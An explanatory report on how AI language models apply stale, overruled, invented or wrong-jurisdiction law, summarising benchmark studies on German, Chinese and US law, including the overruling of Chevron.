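# Outdated and invented law in AI systems that judge whether acts are lawful

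## What must an AI know to judge whether an act is lawful?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text from patterns in very large collections of writing. People now ask them legal questions, such as whether an employer may withhold pay, whether a police search was proper, or whether a contract is binding. A correct answer depends on the rules that applied when and where the act happened. Models often lack those rules. Their training data includes repealed statutes and court decisions that later courts rejected, and they also cite cases and sections of statutes that never existed.

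A fictional German tenancy dispute illustrates the problem. It is one of 312 test questions about amended German statutes in *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026). On 10 February 2025 a tenant receives notice that his landlord is ending the lease. He cannot find another flat, so on 20 February he emails the landlord, objects to the termination and describes his hardship. The landlord replies that the objection does not count because the tenant should have sent a letter signed by hand. Is the objection valid?

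According to the German legal publisher Haufe, a residential tenant may object to an otherwise effective termination and demand that the lease continue if losing the home would be a hardship that the landlord's legitimate interests do not justify. Until the end of 2024, Section 574b of the German Civil Code required the tenant to object in writing, which in German law means with a handwritten signature, so an email was not enough. Since 1 January 2025, the tenant has been able to object in "text form", which includes email and requires only a legible declaration on a durable medium that names the person making it.

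A model whose training data holds only the older text will judge in the landlord's favor, and its answer will look competent because the section exists and the conclusion follows from the old wording. A landlord who relies on that answer may ignore a valid objection and sue for eviction on weak legal grounds, while a tenant may give up a valid objection.

According to *Place Matters* (2025), surveys in Czechia, the UK and California suggest that ordinary people increasingly turn to chatbots for legal information on personal matters. Lawyers use them too. Prior and colleagues cite a Thomson Reuters survey of 1,702 respondents, mostly from common-law countries, in which the use of such tools in legal practice rose from 14% in 2024 to 26% in 2025; 73% of the users named legal research as an application. AI agents carry out tasks as well as answer questions, and an agent that builds a website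 can infringe copyright while doing so. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys proposals for agents that comply with the law. An agent that refuses illegal actions must first judge whether an action is legal, often with no lawyer there to check its judgment.

### The text in force

Legislatures mostly change statutes, the written rules they enact, by replacing words in them. The Bundestag, the lower house of Germany's parliament, passed the *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz*, an act meant to cut paperwork, on 26 September 2024. Article 14 of the act changes section 574b in one line, which replaces the German for "in writing" with the German for "in text form" and gives no date. A reader has to find the date in Article 74, at the very end. Under that article, the act takes effect on the first day of the quarter after its official publication,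 subject to twelve further paragraphs of exceptions with dates from January 2024 to January 2030. The new wording of section 574b took effect on 1 January 2025.

To judge an act, an AI needs the text in force, meaning the version of a provision that applied on the date that matters for that act. Often this is not the latest version. Another test question by Prior and colleagues concerns a police officer who, on 3 March 2017, orders a blood sample from a driver he suspects of being drunk, although a judge is on duty and available. The order was unlawful because at that time only a judge could give it, unless delay would have endangered the evidence. An amendment of 24 August 2017 allowed the police to order such samples themselves for certain traffic offences, so anyone who checks the officer's conduct against the present code will wrongly call it lawful.

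An AI must also know the transitional rules. The same 2024 act relaxed the formal requirements for long commercial leases, but it kept the older text in force for another year for existing leases, unless the parties agreed to change the lease in the meantime. So in February 2025, two shopkeepers in one building could have been subject to different versions of the same section.

### What a model holds and what it can look up

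Every model has a training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Two of the models that Prior and colleagues tested, ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, have cutoffs before November 2024, and the text-form rule took effect in January 2025. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its training without looking anything up. The name comes from the model's parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards.

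A model may give outdated law even when the law changed before its training cutoff. A model with a cutoff in October 2024 may have been trained on the text of the paperwork act, which the Bundestag had already passed. But nearly everything written about section 574b up to then described the requirement of a signed letter, and that older text would probably outweigh a few late documents. Some evidence for this comes from medicine. Prior and colleagues describe a study by Vladika and colleagues, who found that models often gave outdated answers to medical questions because older literature saturated their training data.

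The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the results to the model before it answers. With the present section 574b in its input, a model no longer has to depend on the older text from its training. The answer then depends on whether the collection contains the right version and whether the search selects it. Germany has no public, legally authoritative database of past consolidated statutes in machine-readable form, so Prior and colleagues had to take past statutes from a privately run website. A system with access only to current official texts would retrieve the wrong law for the 2017 blood sample.

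### Precedent and jurisdiction

Statutes are only part of the law. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes the standard contrast between common-law and civil-law systems. In common-law systems, such as those of England and most of the United States, courts base their rulings on both legislation and precedents, which are earlier decisions that guide or bind later courts. In civil-law systems, such as Germany's, codes are the main source of law and earlier decisions do not formally bind courts.

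An AI may need to know case law even where a statute covers the question. The German Civil Code lets a tenant plead that he cannot find a suitable replacement home, but according to Haufe, the courts do not accept a tight housing market as sufficient proof. They require a concrete account of his search. A system that had read the code but none of the case law would probably overestimate the tenant's chances.

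To use a precedent, one needs to know its holding, the point of law that the court decided, as distinct from its other remarks. One also needs to know whether it is still law, because a court with the power to do so can overrule it. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the US Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade*, its 1973 decision that the Constitution protects a right to abortion. Amending a statute changes its wording, but overruling *Roe* left the text of the decision unchanged, so a reader with only that text could not tell that it is no longer law. Lawyers therefore check a citator, a service that records how later courts and legislatures have treated a case or statute.

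An AI must first know whose law to apply. People who ask chatbots legal questions often leave out the jurisdiction, which is a territory or legal system with its own rules and courts. A question in German about a lease might come from Berlin, Vienna or Zurich. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) reports that the jurisdiction a chatbot infers depends on the language of the question, and that the inference can be wrong even when the answer is fluent and plausible. Even when the jurisdiction is clear, models know the law of some places better than others. *Place Matters* reports that the rate at which leading commercial models state false legal facts is significantly associated with place.

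Choosing a jurisdiction is even harder for AI agents. Kolt and colleagues write that it could be the country where the system operates, where its servers are located, where its developer, deployer or user is based, or where its actions affect people. They add that it is unclear who has the authority to choose among these.

### Settled and open questions

A legal question is settled if competent lawyers who had seen all current authority would give the same answer, and open if they would reasonably disagree about how a court would rule. "Authority" means any source that a court would treat as law or as a guide to it, such as a statute or a precedent.

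In the tenancy dispute, it is settled that an email was good enough in February 2025, because any lawyer who reads the amended section will agree. On the facts given, it is probably still open whether the tenant may stay in the flat. If the landlord insists on ending the lease, he has to sue, and the court will weigh the tenant's hardship against the landlord's interests. Two good lawyers could easily predict different outcomes. Kolt and colleagues say this kind of indeterminacy arises because people must apply incomplete rules and high-level principles to situations that nobody anticipated. They add that precedent and canons of interpretation (conventional rules for reading legal texts) narrow the range of answers but do not reduce it to one.

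The phrase "with all current authority before them" in these definitions makes settledness a fact about the law, regardless of what a particular lawyer or model knows. On 31 December 2024 the question about the form of the objection was settled against the tenant, and a day later it was settled in his favour. It was never open, though people may have been confused about it in January.

For the same reason, a system that tries to predict how courts would rule must first establish which authorities exist and are still valid. A prediction based on a repealed section or an invented case relies on material that a judge who applies the law properly will ignore. Even a model that reasons flawlessly will reach the wrong result if it starts from the pre-2025 wording of section 574b.

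Where the law is stable, a program could predict outcomes tolerably well by learning from thousands of past judgments which kinds of tenant tend to win, without ever consulting a statute. But past judgments reflect the law of their own time. ChronosLex, a study cited by Prior and colleagues, found that models that sort legal texts into categories did substantially worse on later legal periods when trained on older ones. For the tenant's email, judgments from before 2025 on whether an unsigned objection counts would mislead the program.

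An AI needs to know the authorities just as much when it judges that a question is open. Calling a question open means claiming, among other things, that no statute or higher court has resolved it. Nobody can responsibly claim that from a partial collection of authorities, because a single missing decision could make the claim false.

### Four kinds of error

A system can get the authorities wrong in four ways that matter for a judgment of lawfulness.

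An AI may apply stale law, meaning a rule that was once valid but that a legislature or court has since amended, repealed or overruled. The tenant who is told in February 2025 that he needs a handwritten signature is an example.

An AI may cite an authority that does not exist. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, put 100 questions on Ukrainian law to four commercial models and checked the statute articles they cited. One answer relied on Article 393 of the Housing Code, which ends at Article 193.

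An AI may describe a real authority wrongly. Suppose a chatbot cites section 574b, which is current German law, and adds that the tenant's email was invalid unless it listed his reasons for hardship. Haufe notes that the email can be valid without them. The tenant should supply his reasons promptly if the landlord asks, and if he doesn't, he may have to pay legal costs even if he wins. The term "hallucinated authority" covers both this error and invented sources, because in both cases the cited support for the claim is missing.

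An AI may also apply a rule from the wrong jurisdiction. If a tenant in Vienna asks in German about a notice of termination, the AI may accurately describe section 574b of the German Civil Code, but that section does not apply to him because Austria has its own civil code.

Ovcharov's classification differs slightly from the list above, with false argumentation (logically invalid chains of legal reasoning) in place of misdescribed sources. Invalid reasoning is a real failing, but it can occur even when every source is correct, so it is a separate question from what a system knows.

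The distinctions matter in practice because different checks catch different errors. The simplest automatic check, looking up whether the cited section exists, would catch Article 393 but pass the other three examples, which each cite a real section of the German Civil Code.

An outside observer sometimes cannot tell whether an AI invented a rule or cited a repealed one. Another answer in Ovcharov's test cited Article 261 of the Ukrainian Labour Code. The code runs to Article 265, so the number is plausible, but the article does not appear in any of the 37,018 current and historical entries that his legislation registry holds for that code. Articles 262 and 264 are missing too. Repealed provisions would leave a cluster of gaps like this, in which case the model cited outdated law, but the registry's historical text could also be incomplete. Ovcharov thought repeal was the better explanation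 but could not establish it, so he recorded the citation as indeterminate.

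## What goes wrong when a statute is amended?

After a legislature amends a statute, an AI can apply the wrong version in two ways. It may judge a new act by the old text, because the change came after its training data ended. A model that makes this mistake in February 2025 tells the landlord that his tenant's email does not count. It may also judge an old act by the new text, even if it can state both versions and the date of the change. A model that never saw the new wording needs to be given it, but one that has both versions and picks the wrong one has to work out which date decides the case, and more documents may not help with that.

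### A test with German statutes

Prior and colleagues designed their 312 questions to catch both errors. They took dated versions of six federal statutes on civil law, criminal procedure, taxation, building and commerce. They used Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a Google model, to look for amendments that changed someone's rights, duties, deadlines or amounts, and to write a case that depended on each change, with a reference answer. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer then checked all 697 drafts and kept 312. They rejected drafts if the amendment was only editorial, if the answer contained legal errors, or if the outcome was the same under either version. Because of the last criterion, a model that applies the wrong version should usually reach the wrong outcome.

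In 115 of the questions, the facts postdate an amendment that took effect after 1 November 2024, past the cutoff of the two models tested on them. In 113 others, the facts predate an amendment, so the older text applies, as with the 2017 blood sample. The remaining 84 also need an older text but combine several sections. In one of these, an auditor negligently approves false accounts in March 2020 and causes a loss of €1.2 million. The Commercial Code then capped liability for such negligence at €1 million. The cap for companies of this kind is now €1.5 million, so a model that applies the current section will award the full loss.

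Each model answered in four settings. In one it had only its memory, and in another it could use web search results. The other two used retrieval from the dated statute versions. In both, software extracted the date from the question and discarded every version not in force on that date, while the model named the relevant statute. One system then compared numerical representations of the question and the statute's passages, and gave the model the sections containing the six closest matches. The other showed the model the statute's table of contents and let it choose sections.

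Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, graded the answers from 0 to 1 on the outcome, the reasoning, the choice of provisions and the choice of version. To check the grades, a legal expert independently scored 192 of the answers. Overall agreement was good, with a kappa of 0.75 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Agreement was highest on outcomes, at 0.86, and lowest on the choice of provisions, at 0.55, so the outcome scores are the most reliable. The table shows the share of questions on which each model got full marks for the outcome.

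| Questions | Model | Memory only | Web search | Dated versions, by table of contents | Dated versions, by similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff (115) | ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% | 83% |
| After the cutoff (115) | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 83% | 87% |
| Older text, one section (113) | ChatGPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% | 73% |
| Older text, one section (113) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 81% | 79% |
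| Older text, one section (113) | DeepSeek v3.2 | 37% | 40% | 44% | 50% |
| Older text, several sections (84) | ChatGPT-5.2 | 43% | 39% | 62% | 57% |
| Older text, several sections (84) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 64% | 79% | 74% |
| Older text, several sections (84) | DeepSeek v3.2 | 27% | 30% | 45% | 39% |

### Old law applied to new facts

Answering from memory, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 40% of the post-cutoff questions and applied the right version of the law on 14%. Its reasoning earned full marks on none of the questions.

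The 40% of answers that were correct are probably a mix of guesses and mistakes that cancelled out. Many of the questions ask whether something was lawful or valid, and random guessing would get half of those right. A model that consistently applied the old text would do far worse, since the reviewers kept only questions on which the version of the statute changes the outcome. Mistakes would cancel out if, for instance, a model applied no form requirement at all and so called the tenant's email valid.

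The zero counts only perfect scores, and ChatGPT-5.1's reasoning averaged about 0.2 out of 1. The grader was strict, and even with the dated statutes to draw on, the model's reasoning earned full marks on only 46% to 50% of the questions. That is still far more than none of the 115 questions.

ChatGPT-5.1 also never refused to answer, although the prompt gave all models a fixed sentence to return if they lacked the information. The prompt told them to rely solely on the legal texts provided, but there were none, so a model that took it literally would have refused every time. Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused 22 times and got 28 of the other 93 outcomes right, or about 30%. Refusals are much less dangerous than confident errors here, because a lawyer who gets a refusal will look up the section, while one who gets an answer that confidently applies a superseded rule has no reason to.

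Web search helped Claude Sonnet 3.7 a good deal but ChatGPT-5.1 very little. With search available, Claude applied the right version of the statute on 56% of the questions and ChatGPT-5.1 on only 17%. Search was optional for both models, so part of the problem may be that a model does not always check an old text it has memorized.

Retrieval from statutes labelled by date raised both models' accuracy to between 83% and 87%. The two retrieval methods did not differ significantly, so the main gain seems to come from having the right versions in the collection. Even then, the models got about one outcome in six wrong and applied the wrong version on more than a quarter of the questions.

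### When a model's knowledge really ends

Developers usually publish a single training cutoff, but *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) shows that this date can mislead. The paper defines a model's effective cutoff for a resource, such as an encyclopedia or a legal code, as the date of the version that best matches what the model learned. In its example, a layperson wants tax advice from a model that has an advertised cutoff of 2023 but learned the 2022 version of the tax code.

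To measure effective cutoffs, they collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023. For each model, they found the month whose versions had the lowest perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. RedPajama's training data included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the model best matched the versions from mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in its training data came from before 2023, because new scrapes of the web contain many old pages and deduplication software misses copies that differ slightly.

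Repetition in training data seems to matter a great deal. Another dataset, the Pile, included a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and models trained on it closely matched the March 2020 version. Deduplication moved the effective cutoff to an earlier date. Repetition probably affects statutes in the same way, because later scrapes keep collecting web pages that quote the old wording.

Those were small open models, and the method needs access to a model's internal probabilities. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) can test commercial models too. It uses 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looks for the dates at which a model's answers suddenly get worse. For Grok-4 that was late 2024, close to the November 2024 cutoff that its developer xAI declared. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, it was September 2023, ten months before the declared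 cutoff of July 2024. It still tried to answer about two thirds of the later questions.

Claude Sonnet 4 had a declared cutoff of January 2025, and its answers became much worse for questions dated December 2024. But they had already worsened for questions dated February 2023, when the average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 out of 2 and refusals rose from 29% to 47%. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have trained the model mainly on data up to early 2023 and added a limited amount of later material. That may be right, but at least eleven of the models they tested, from nine companies, show a first drop in the second half of February 2023. This suggests a shared cause, such as harder questions from that date on or a change in the web text that all the companies collect.

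Asking the model for its cutoff is no substitute. Grok-4 gave a date about a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021.

A model's knowledge of the law may not match any single date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reports a test of small OLMo 2 models, whose data runs to about 2023, on 18 recurring facts whose right answers change over the years. Some answers were current, others had been correct in earlier years, and the results did not point clearly to one year. If the same is true of statutes, a model may hold the 2024 text of one section and the 2019 text of the next.

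Pęzik and colleagues came across this problem by accident when they asked Llama 3.1 70B whether manufacturing workers with a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre needed intervention. The model relied on outdated American workplace standards, which had higher, less protective thresholds, and expressed no doubt. The EU had set its limit at 15 micrograms in February 2024, probably after the model's training data ended.

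### How staleness adds up

Most sections of most statutes stay the same from one year to the next, so a model that is a little out of date will usually still be right. A rough calculation shows how the risk grows. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, found that 2.3% of the citations in their older benchmark on the Thai civil code were out of date after two years. Suppose that provisions change at this rate everywhere. The chance that a given provision has changed *t* months after the cutoff is then

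1 − 0.977^(*t*/24).

For a model 18 months past its cutoff, the chance that a given provision has changed is about 1.7%. If an answer depends on five provisions that change independently, the chance that at least one has changed is 1 − 0.977^(5 × 18/24), or about 8.4%. With ten provisions it is 16%.

The delay should be measured from the effective cutoff, however. GPT-OSS-120B's effective cutoff seems to be ten months before its declared one, which would put the model 28 months behind. The risk would then rise to 2.7% per provision and 12.7% for the answer with five provisions.

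The calculation assumes a constant rate of amendment, but the actual rate varies. China's Civil Code replaced nine statutes at once in 2021, and some fields change faster than others. In Akarajaradwong and colleagues' older benchmarks, 72% of the cited tax sections had changed at some point, against 25% of the cited civil code sections. They also found that half of the Thai Supreme Court decisions from the 2010s cited at least one section that was rewritten within five years. At the constant rate, we would expect only about 25% for decisions that cite five sections.

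The assumption of independence also fails, because one act often amends several related sections. If the five provisions always changed together, the risk for the whole answer would be 1.7%, the same as for one provision. However the changes are related, the risk for five provisions is between 1.7% and 8.7%, and assuming independence gives a figure near the top of that range. But changes made together also do more damage, because an answer that relies on those provisions is then wrong in several places.

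Two other biases affect the use of 8.4% as an estimate of wrong answers. Some amendments are editorial and don't change the answer, which makes the estimate too high. The opposite bias arises because people have more reason to ask about a rule that has just changed than about one that has stood for decades, and the risk for those questions is much higher than average. The German post-cutoff questions are the extreme case, since every one of them concerns a changed provision.

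### New law applied to old facts

The calculation also leaves out the opposite error, which does not depend on the cutoff. A model with perfectly up-to-date knowledge can still apply today's text to an act from 2017.

Prior and colleagues found that models often applied the wrong version of a statute to older cases. Answering from memory, ChatGPT-5.2 fully met the test of applying the right version on 35% of the single-section questions, Claude Opus 4.5 on 15% and DeepSeek v3.2 on 12%. The researchers were less sure of the cause. They split the questions at 30 October 2014, and models with web search scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher on the more recent cases than on the older ones. Search engines tend to favor recent pages, which show the current text. When models answered from memory or were given the dated statutes, the difference was small and not statistically significant. Prior and colleagues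 therefore call their evidence that the models themselves prefer newer law "mixed".

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, found a much clearer preference in China. They gathered 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half applying the Civil Code and half the statutes it replaced. Courts still apply the replaced statutes because the law at the time of the events usually governs, and a dispute decided in 2023 may concern a guarantee from 2016. A model is given the facts and the plaintiff's claims, but not the court's reasoning, and must list the provisions that apply.

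The score is the number of provisions that appear on both the model's list and the court's, in the same version, divided by the number on either list. Suppose the court cited three articles of the old Contract Law. A model that lists two of them and one irrelevant article scores 2 out of 4, or 0.5. This is a strict measure, and a score of 0.24 does not mean that the model got 24% of the cases right.

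Huang and colleagues tested nine models four times on samples of 100 cases from each half. All nine scored above 0.70 on cases under the Civil Code but below 0.25 on cases under the earlier statutes. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on the Civil Code cases, at 0.84. GPT-5.4 scored highest on the earlier-statute cases, at 0.24, and Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 0.014. For each model, 69% to 94% of errors were citations of the Civil Code where an earlier statute governed, and at most 14% were the reverse.

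Newer models do better, but they still score lower on old-law cases than on new-law cases. GPT-5.6 Sol scored up to 0.41 on old-law cases and Claude Opus 5.5 about 0.3, while both stayed near 0.7 on new-law cases. Some of the progress may be a general shift toward older statutes. When GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning effort was raised from none to medium, its score rose from 0.12 to 0.41 on old-law cases and fell from 0.79 to 0.68 on new-law cases. The gain is much larger than the loss, so the model also got better at telling the two kinds of case apart.

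### Do the models know the older law?

Huang and colleagues next tested whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge. In one test, the models had to say whether a provision came from the Civil Code or from the statute that preceded it. The two inheritance laws, for example, differ in whether the children of a sibling who died first can inherit in the sibling's place. The models got 88% to 100% of these 50 questions right. A second test had 16 questions on which law applies to events before or after the Code took effect, and all the models scored above 80%.

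This suggests that the models mostly have the knowledge they need but fail to use it. The tests are easy, though. Each question offers two options, so guessing gets half of them right. The main task is harder because the models must name the right article of a replaced statute unaided, rather than recognize a text on the page.

*LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models could recall which version of a named Chinese statute was in force on a given date. For the Arbitration Law on 2 March 1998, for instance, the answer was the original version, which the legislature amended in 2009. Gemini 3 Flash did best, scoring 61% with reasoning on, and GPT-5.4 scored 60% with reasoning off. In about 85% of the errors, the model named the right statute but got the version wrong. GPT-5.4 mostly left the version out, while LegalOne-8B, a small model trained on legal data, mostly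 invented one.

Reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, did not fix this. GPT-5.4 left out the version less often but made up versions more often, and its score barely moved. Reasoning did help when Li and colleagues asked a yes-or-no question about whether a given version was in force on a given date. GPT-5.4 rose from 67% to 91% and Gemini 3 Flash from 64% to 93%. So the finding that the models know the older law holds much better when they are asked to confirm a version than when they have to name it themselves.

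The Chinese cases show a similar limit. More reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score on old-law cases from 0.02 to 0.24, but Claude Opus 4.6 stayed between 0.014 and 0.026 at every reasoning setting. Huang and colleagues found that the small Qwen3-30B scored 0.29, the best of the nine models without help, but its reasoning version scored 0.02. Scores on public benchmarks of scientific, academic and coding ability hardly predicted scores on old-law cases. The rank correlations were between 0.15 and 0.19, although they cover only 10 to 13 model configurations.

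Some models did much better when Huang and colleagues added a sentence or two telling them to consider when the events happened and whether the law applied retroactively, without saying which version to choose. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from about 0.14 to about 0.5, and GPT-5.4's, at medium effort, from 0.20 to 0.47. The correlation with the coding benchmark rose to 0.70. A longer hint that also summarized the legal rules raised some models' scores slightly further. Models with reasoning switched off gained little from either hint. Claude Opus 4.6 still scored only 0.16 with the longer hint.

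The hints also made the models less certain. In four models they could run themselves, Huang and colleagues measured how widely the probabilities spread over possible next words where the text discussed which law applied. The spread grew with the hints, as one would expect if the models had been settling on the Civil Code too early. Huang and colleagues note that this does not prove that a model weighed more alternatives.

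Huang and colleagues tested the hints only on old-law cases. A hint that merely pushed a model toward older statutes would produce some of the same improvement, but would make the model worse on cases under the Code. Even with hints, scores stay well below those on new-law cases, and poor recall of the older articles may explain part of the gap.

### Which version a model gives by default

Models do not always prefer new law. *ViAdminShift* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for Vietnam, which redrew its administrative map in 2025. Most of the models that know about the reform still describe the old map when asked a plain question, but describe the new one if the question names the reform. For units that the reform merged into others, 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer at least 89% of the time when the prompt contained no date.

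The amount of training text probably explains both results. By the time developers trained the models in the Chinese test, people had been writing about the Civil Code for years. Vietnam's reform was recent, and most of the training text about the country's districts and addresses described the earlier map. Cheng and colleagues' finding about the Wikipedia copy that appeared three times in the Pile also fits this explanation.

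If this is right, the error around a single amendment changes direction over time. At first, models will tend to apply the old section 574b to new emails, even if they have seen the new text. Some years later, once enough commentary on the new wording has accumulated, they will tend to apply the new version to emails from 2023. Nobody seems to have followed one provision through both stages, so this is a guess.

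A date in the prompt helps only some models. Claude Opus 5.5 and three other models gave the old Vietnamese answer less often when the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's question) contained a date after the reform. *ViAdminShift* also cites work by Gao and colleagues, who told models to behave as if their training had ended earlier. For models without reasoning, this succeeded in only about 19% of cases at suppressing knowledge that depended on a later event.

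### Which date counts

Prior and colleagues' date filter avoids the problem of defaults because the model sees only the version of the statute for the date in question. They report a "substantial drop" in accuracy when they removed the filter for some of the questions, but they give no figures, so it is unclear how much the filter helps.

The filter depends on having the right date. This is easy with the German questions, since each describes a short, dated episode, but real disputes often last years. Under the rules of China's Supreme People's Court, earlier law generally governs events from before the Civil Code, but the Code can apply retroactively where it fills a gap in the earlier law or better protects the parties' rights. For some contracts that span the change, the date of performance matters as well as the date of formation. Huang and colleagues therefore argue that retrieval with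 a date filter cannot settle the question alone. A filter set to the year of a 2016 guarantee will usually find the right law but will miss every exception. It would also fail on the German commercial leases that kept the older text for another year.

Someone also has to produce the dated versions. For *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026), Chinese law students picked out the provisions that had changed significantly across 13 amendment versions of three procedural and criminal statutes from 2000 to 2025, and marked the period during which each text was in force. Where no such collection exists, one could ask a language model to build it from the amending acts. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites experiments in which models doing this task reproduced the amended text exactly in 50% of cases with a single amendment and 21% of cases with a chain of them. Many of the mismatches may be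 harmless, but even a small one could matter, since the whole amendment to the form requirement in section 574b consisted of one phrase.

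## Do models notice when a precedent has been overruled?

An amended statute has dated versions, so software can store them all and choose between them. An overruled precedent such as *Roe* has only one text, and the decision that overruled it is a separate document, sometimes written a century later.

### How a precedent loses force

Suppose that in 1980 a state's highest court decided that a dog owner must pay for a bite only if he knew the dog was dangerous. It also decided that the deadline for suing runs from the day of the bite. This decision could lose force in several ways.

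The simplest form is express overruling. In 2015 the same court writes that it overrules the 1980 decision and that owners must always pay. It may instead drop only the knowledge requirement and keep the ruling on the deadline, so that part of the 1980 opinion is still law.

The court can also overrule without saying so. In 2015 it makes an owner pay although he knew nothing, and it never mentions the 1980 case. Under the definition in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025), a formal model of precedent, a court overrules an earlier case when it has the power to do so and decides a later, relevant case differently. Lawyers can dispute whether the later case is relevant. A lawyer for another dog owner might distinguish the 2015 case, that is, argue that it has no bearing on pets because it involved a guard dog.

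Finally, the legislature may pass an act that makes all owners liable. No court has reconsidered the 1980 decision, so a search of later cases will not show any problem with it until a judge applies the new act.

Only some courts can overrule a given decision. In the formal model, a court can overrule the courts below it, and it can overrule itself if its own decisions do not bind it. The 1980 rule remains law even if a trial judge calls it obsolete. The 2015 decision may also have no value as precedent, for example because the court overlooked an authority that bound it. A system may therefore have to check the status of several cases to establish the status of one.

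### What is left of *Chevron*

In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the US Supreme Court set out two steps for reviewing a federal agency's reading of a statute. A court first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the question. If it had, the court followed what Congress had said. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even if the judges would have read the statute differently.

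In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, decided on 28 June 2024, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means, and that they may no longer defer to an agency just because the statute is ambiguous.

A hypothetical statute requires a permit for every "large plant" without defining the term. In 2025 an agency issues a rule that counts neighboring small plants with the same owner as one large plant. A man who owns four neighboring small plants asks an AI whether the rule is lawful. If the AI relies on *Chevron*, it will reason that Congress did not define the term and that the agency's reading is sensible, so the rule is lawful and he needs a permit. Since *Loper Bright*, a court would look for the best reading of the statute. If the court decided that each plant counts separately, the rule would be unlawful,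 even if the agency's reading was sensible.

Courts often reach the same result with or without *Chevron*. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *After Chevron* (2024) points out that the doctrine mattered only when a court disagreed with an agency's reading of a statute but found it reasonable. With or without the doctrine, the agency's rule fails if the statute plainly rules out its reading and stands if its reading is the best one. An AI that still applies *Chevron* will therefore often reach the right result by luck. A test that scores only outcomes will miss the error unless it includes cases in which the agency's reading is reasonable but not the best.

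An AI that knows about *Loper Bright* can make the opposite mistake and discard decisions that still stand. The Court did not call into question earlier decisions that upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron*, including *Chevron*'s own holding that the Environmental Protection Agency's reading of "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act was lawful. The Court added that a decision's reliance on *Chevron* is not enough reason to overrule it. If the Supreme Court had upheld the plant rule in 2010, the owner would have a much weaker case.

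Two other parts of the older law survive. Under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), judges may still give weight to an agency's view as far as it persuades them, which depends on how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it is. And if a statute actually gives the agency discretion, for instance to decide what counts as a large plant, courts must respect that and check only that the agency stays within its limits. So the label "overruled" is correct for *Chevron*, but it doesn't show which parts of the older law still apply.

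Dates also work differently for precedents than for statutes. The agency issued the fisheries rule in *Loper Bright* while *Chevron* was still law, and two appeals courts relied on *Chevron* when they upheld the rule. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, vacated both judgments and sent the cases back. A date filter like the one Prior and colleagues used for German statutes, set to the day of the agency's act, would have selected *Chevron*, the wrong precedent.

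An AI would also have been wrong to tell a client in 2023, before *Chevron* was overruled, that appeals courts could ignore it. The Supreme Court had not deferred to an agency under *Chevron* since 2016, but it acknowledged in *Loper Bright* that even its "crumbling precedents" bind lower courts.

For forty years judges and scholars described *Chevron* as the governing test, so older texts probably dominate a model's training data, as they do for section 574b. A search for cases on ambiguous statutes would also return many appeals court opinions that state the old test as law, with no warning that it has been overruled.

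### Finding the overruling in the text

*Loper Bright* is easy in one respect, because the Court wrote "*Chevron* is overruled." Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested whether models can find such a statement given the whole opinion. They used 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases from a list in the *Constitution Annotated*, a US government reference work. The list includes only cases that a majority of the Court explicitly said it was overruling. The overruling opinions have a median length of 17,607 words.

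The models received the later opinion with one of three questions. The first was open-ended and asked which case or cases the decision overruled. The second named the earlier case and asked whether the later one overruled it, so the right answer was always "true". The third swapped the two cases, so the right answer was always "false", since no case can overrule a later one. Models could also answer "unknown" to the second and third questions. Another model, GPT-4o, graded the open-ended answers, and its grades matched a human expert's on 98% of a sample.

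| Model | Names every overruled case | Confirms a real overruling | Rejects an impossible one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 1% | 97% |

The two best models failed the open-ended question on more than a quarter of the pairs, even though the prompt contained the answer. The scores of 1% and 2% are so low that something besides poor reading, such as the required answer format, may have contributed. The high scores in the last column mean little, because a model only has to compare two years in the prompt.

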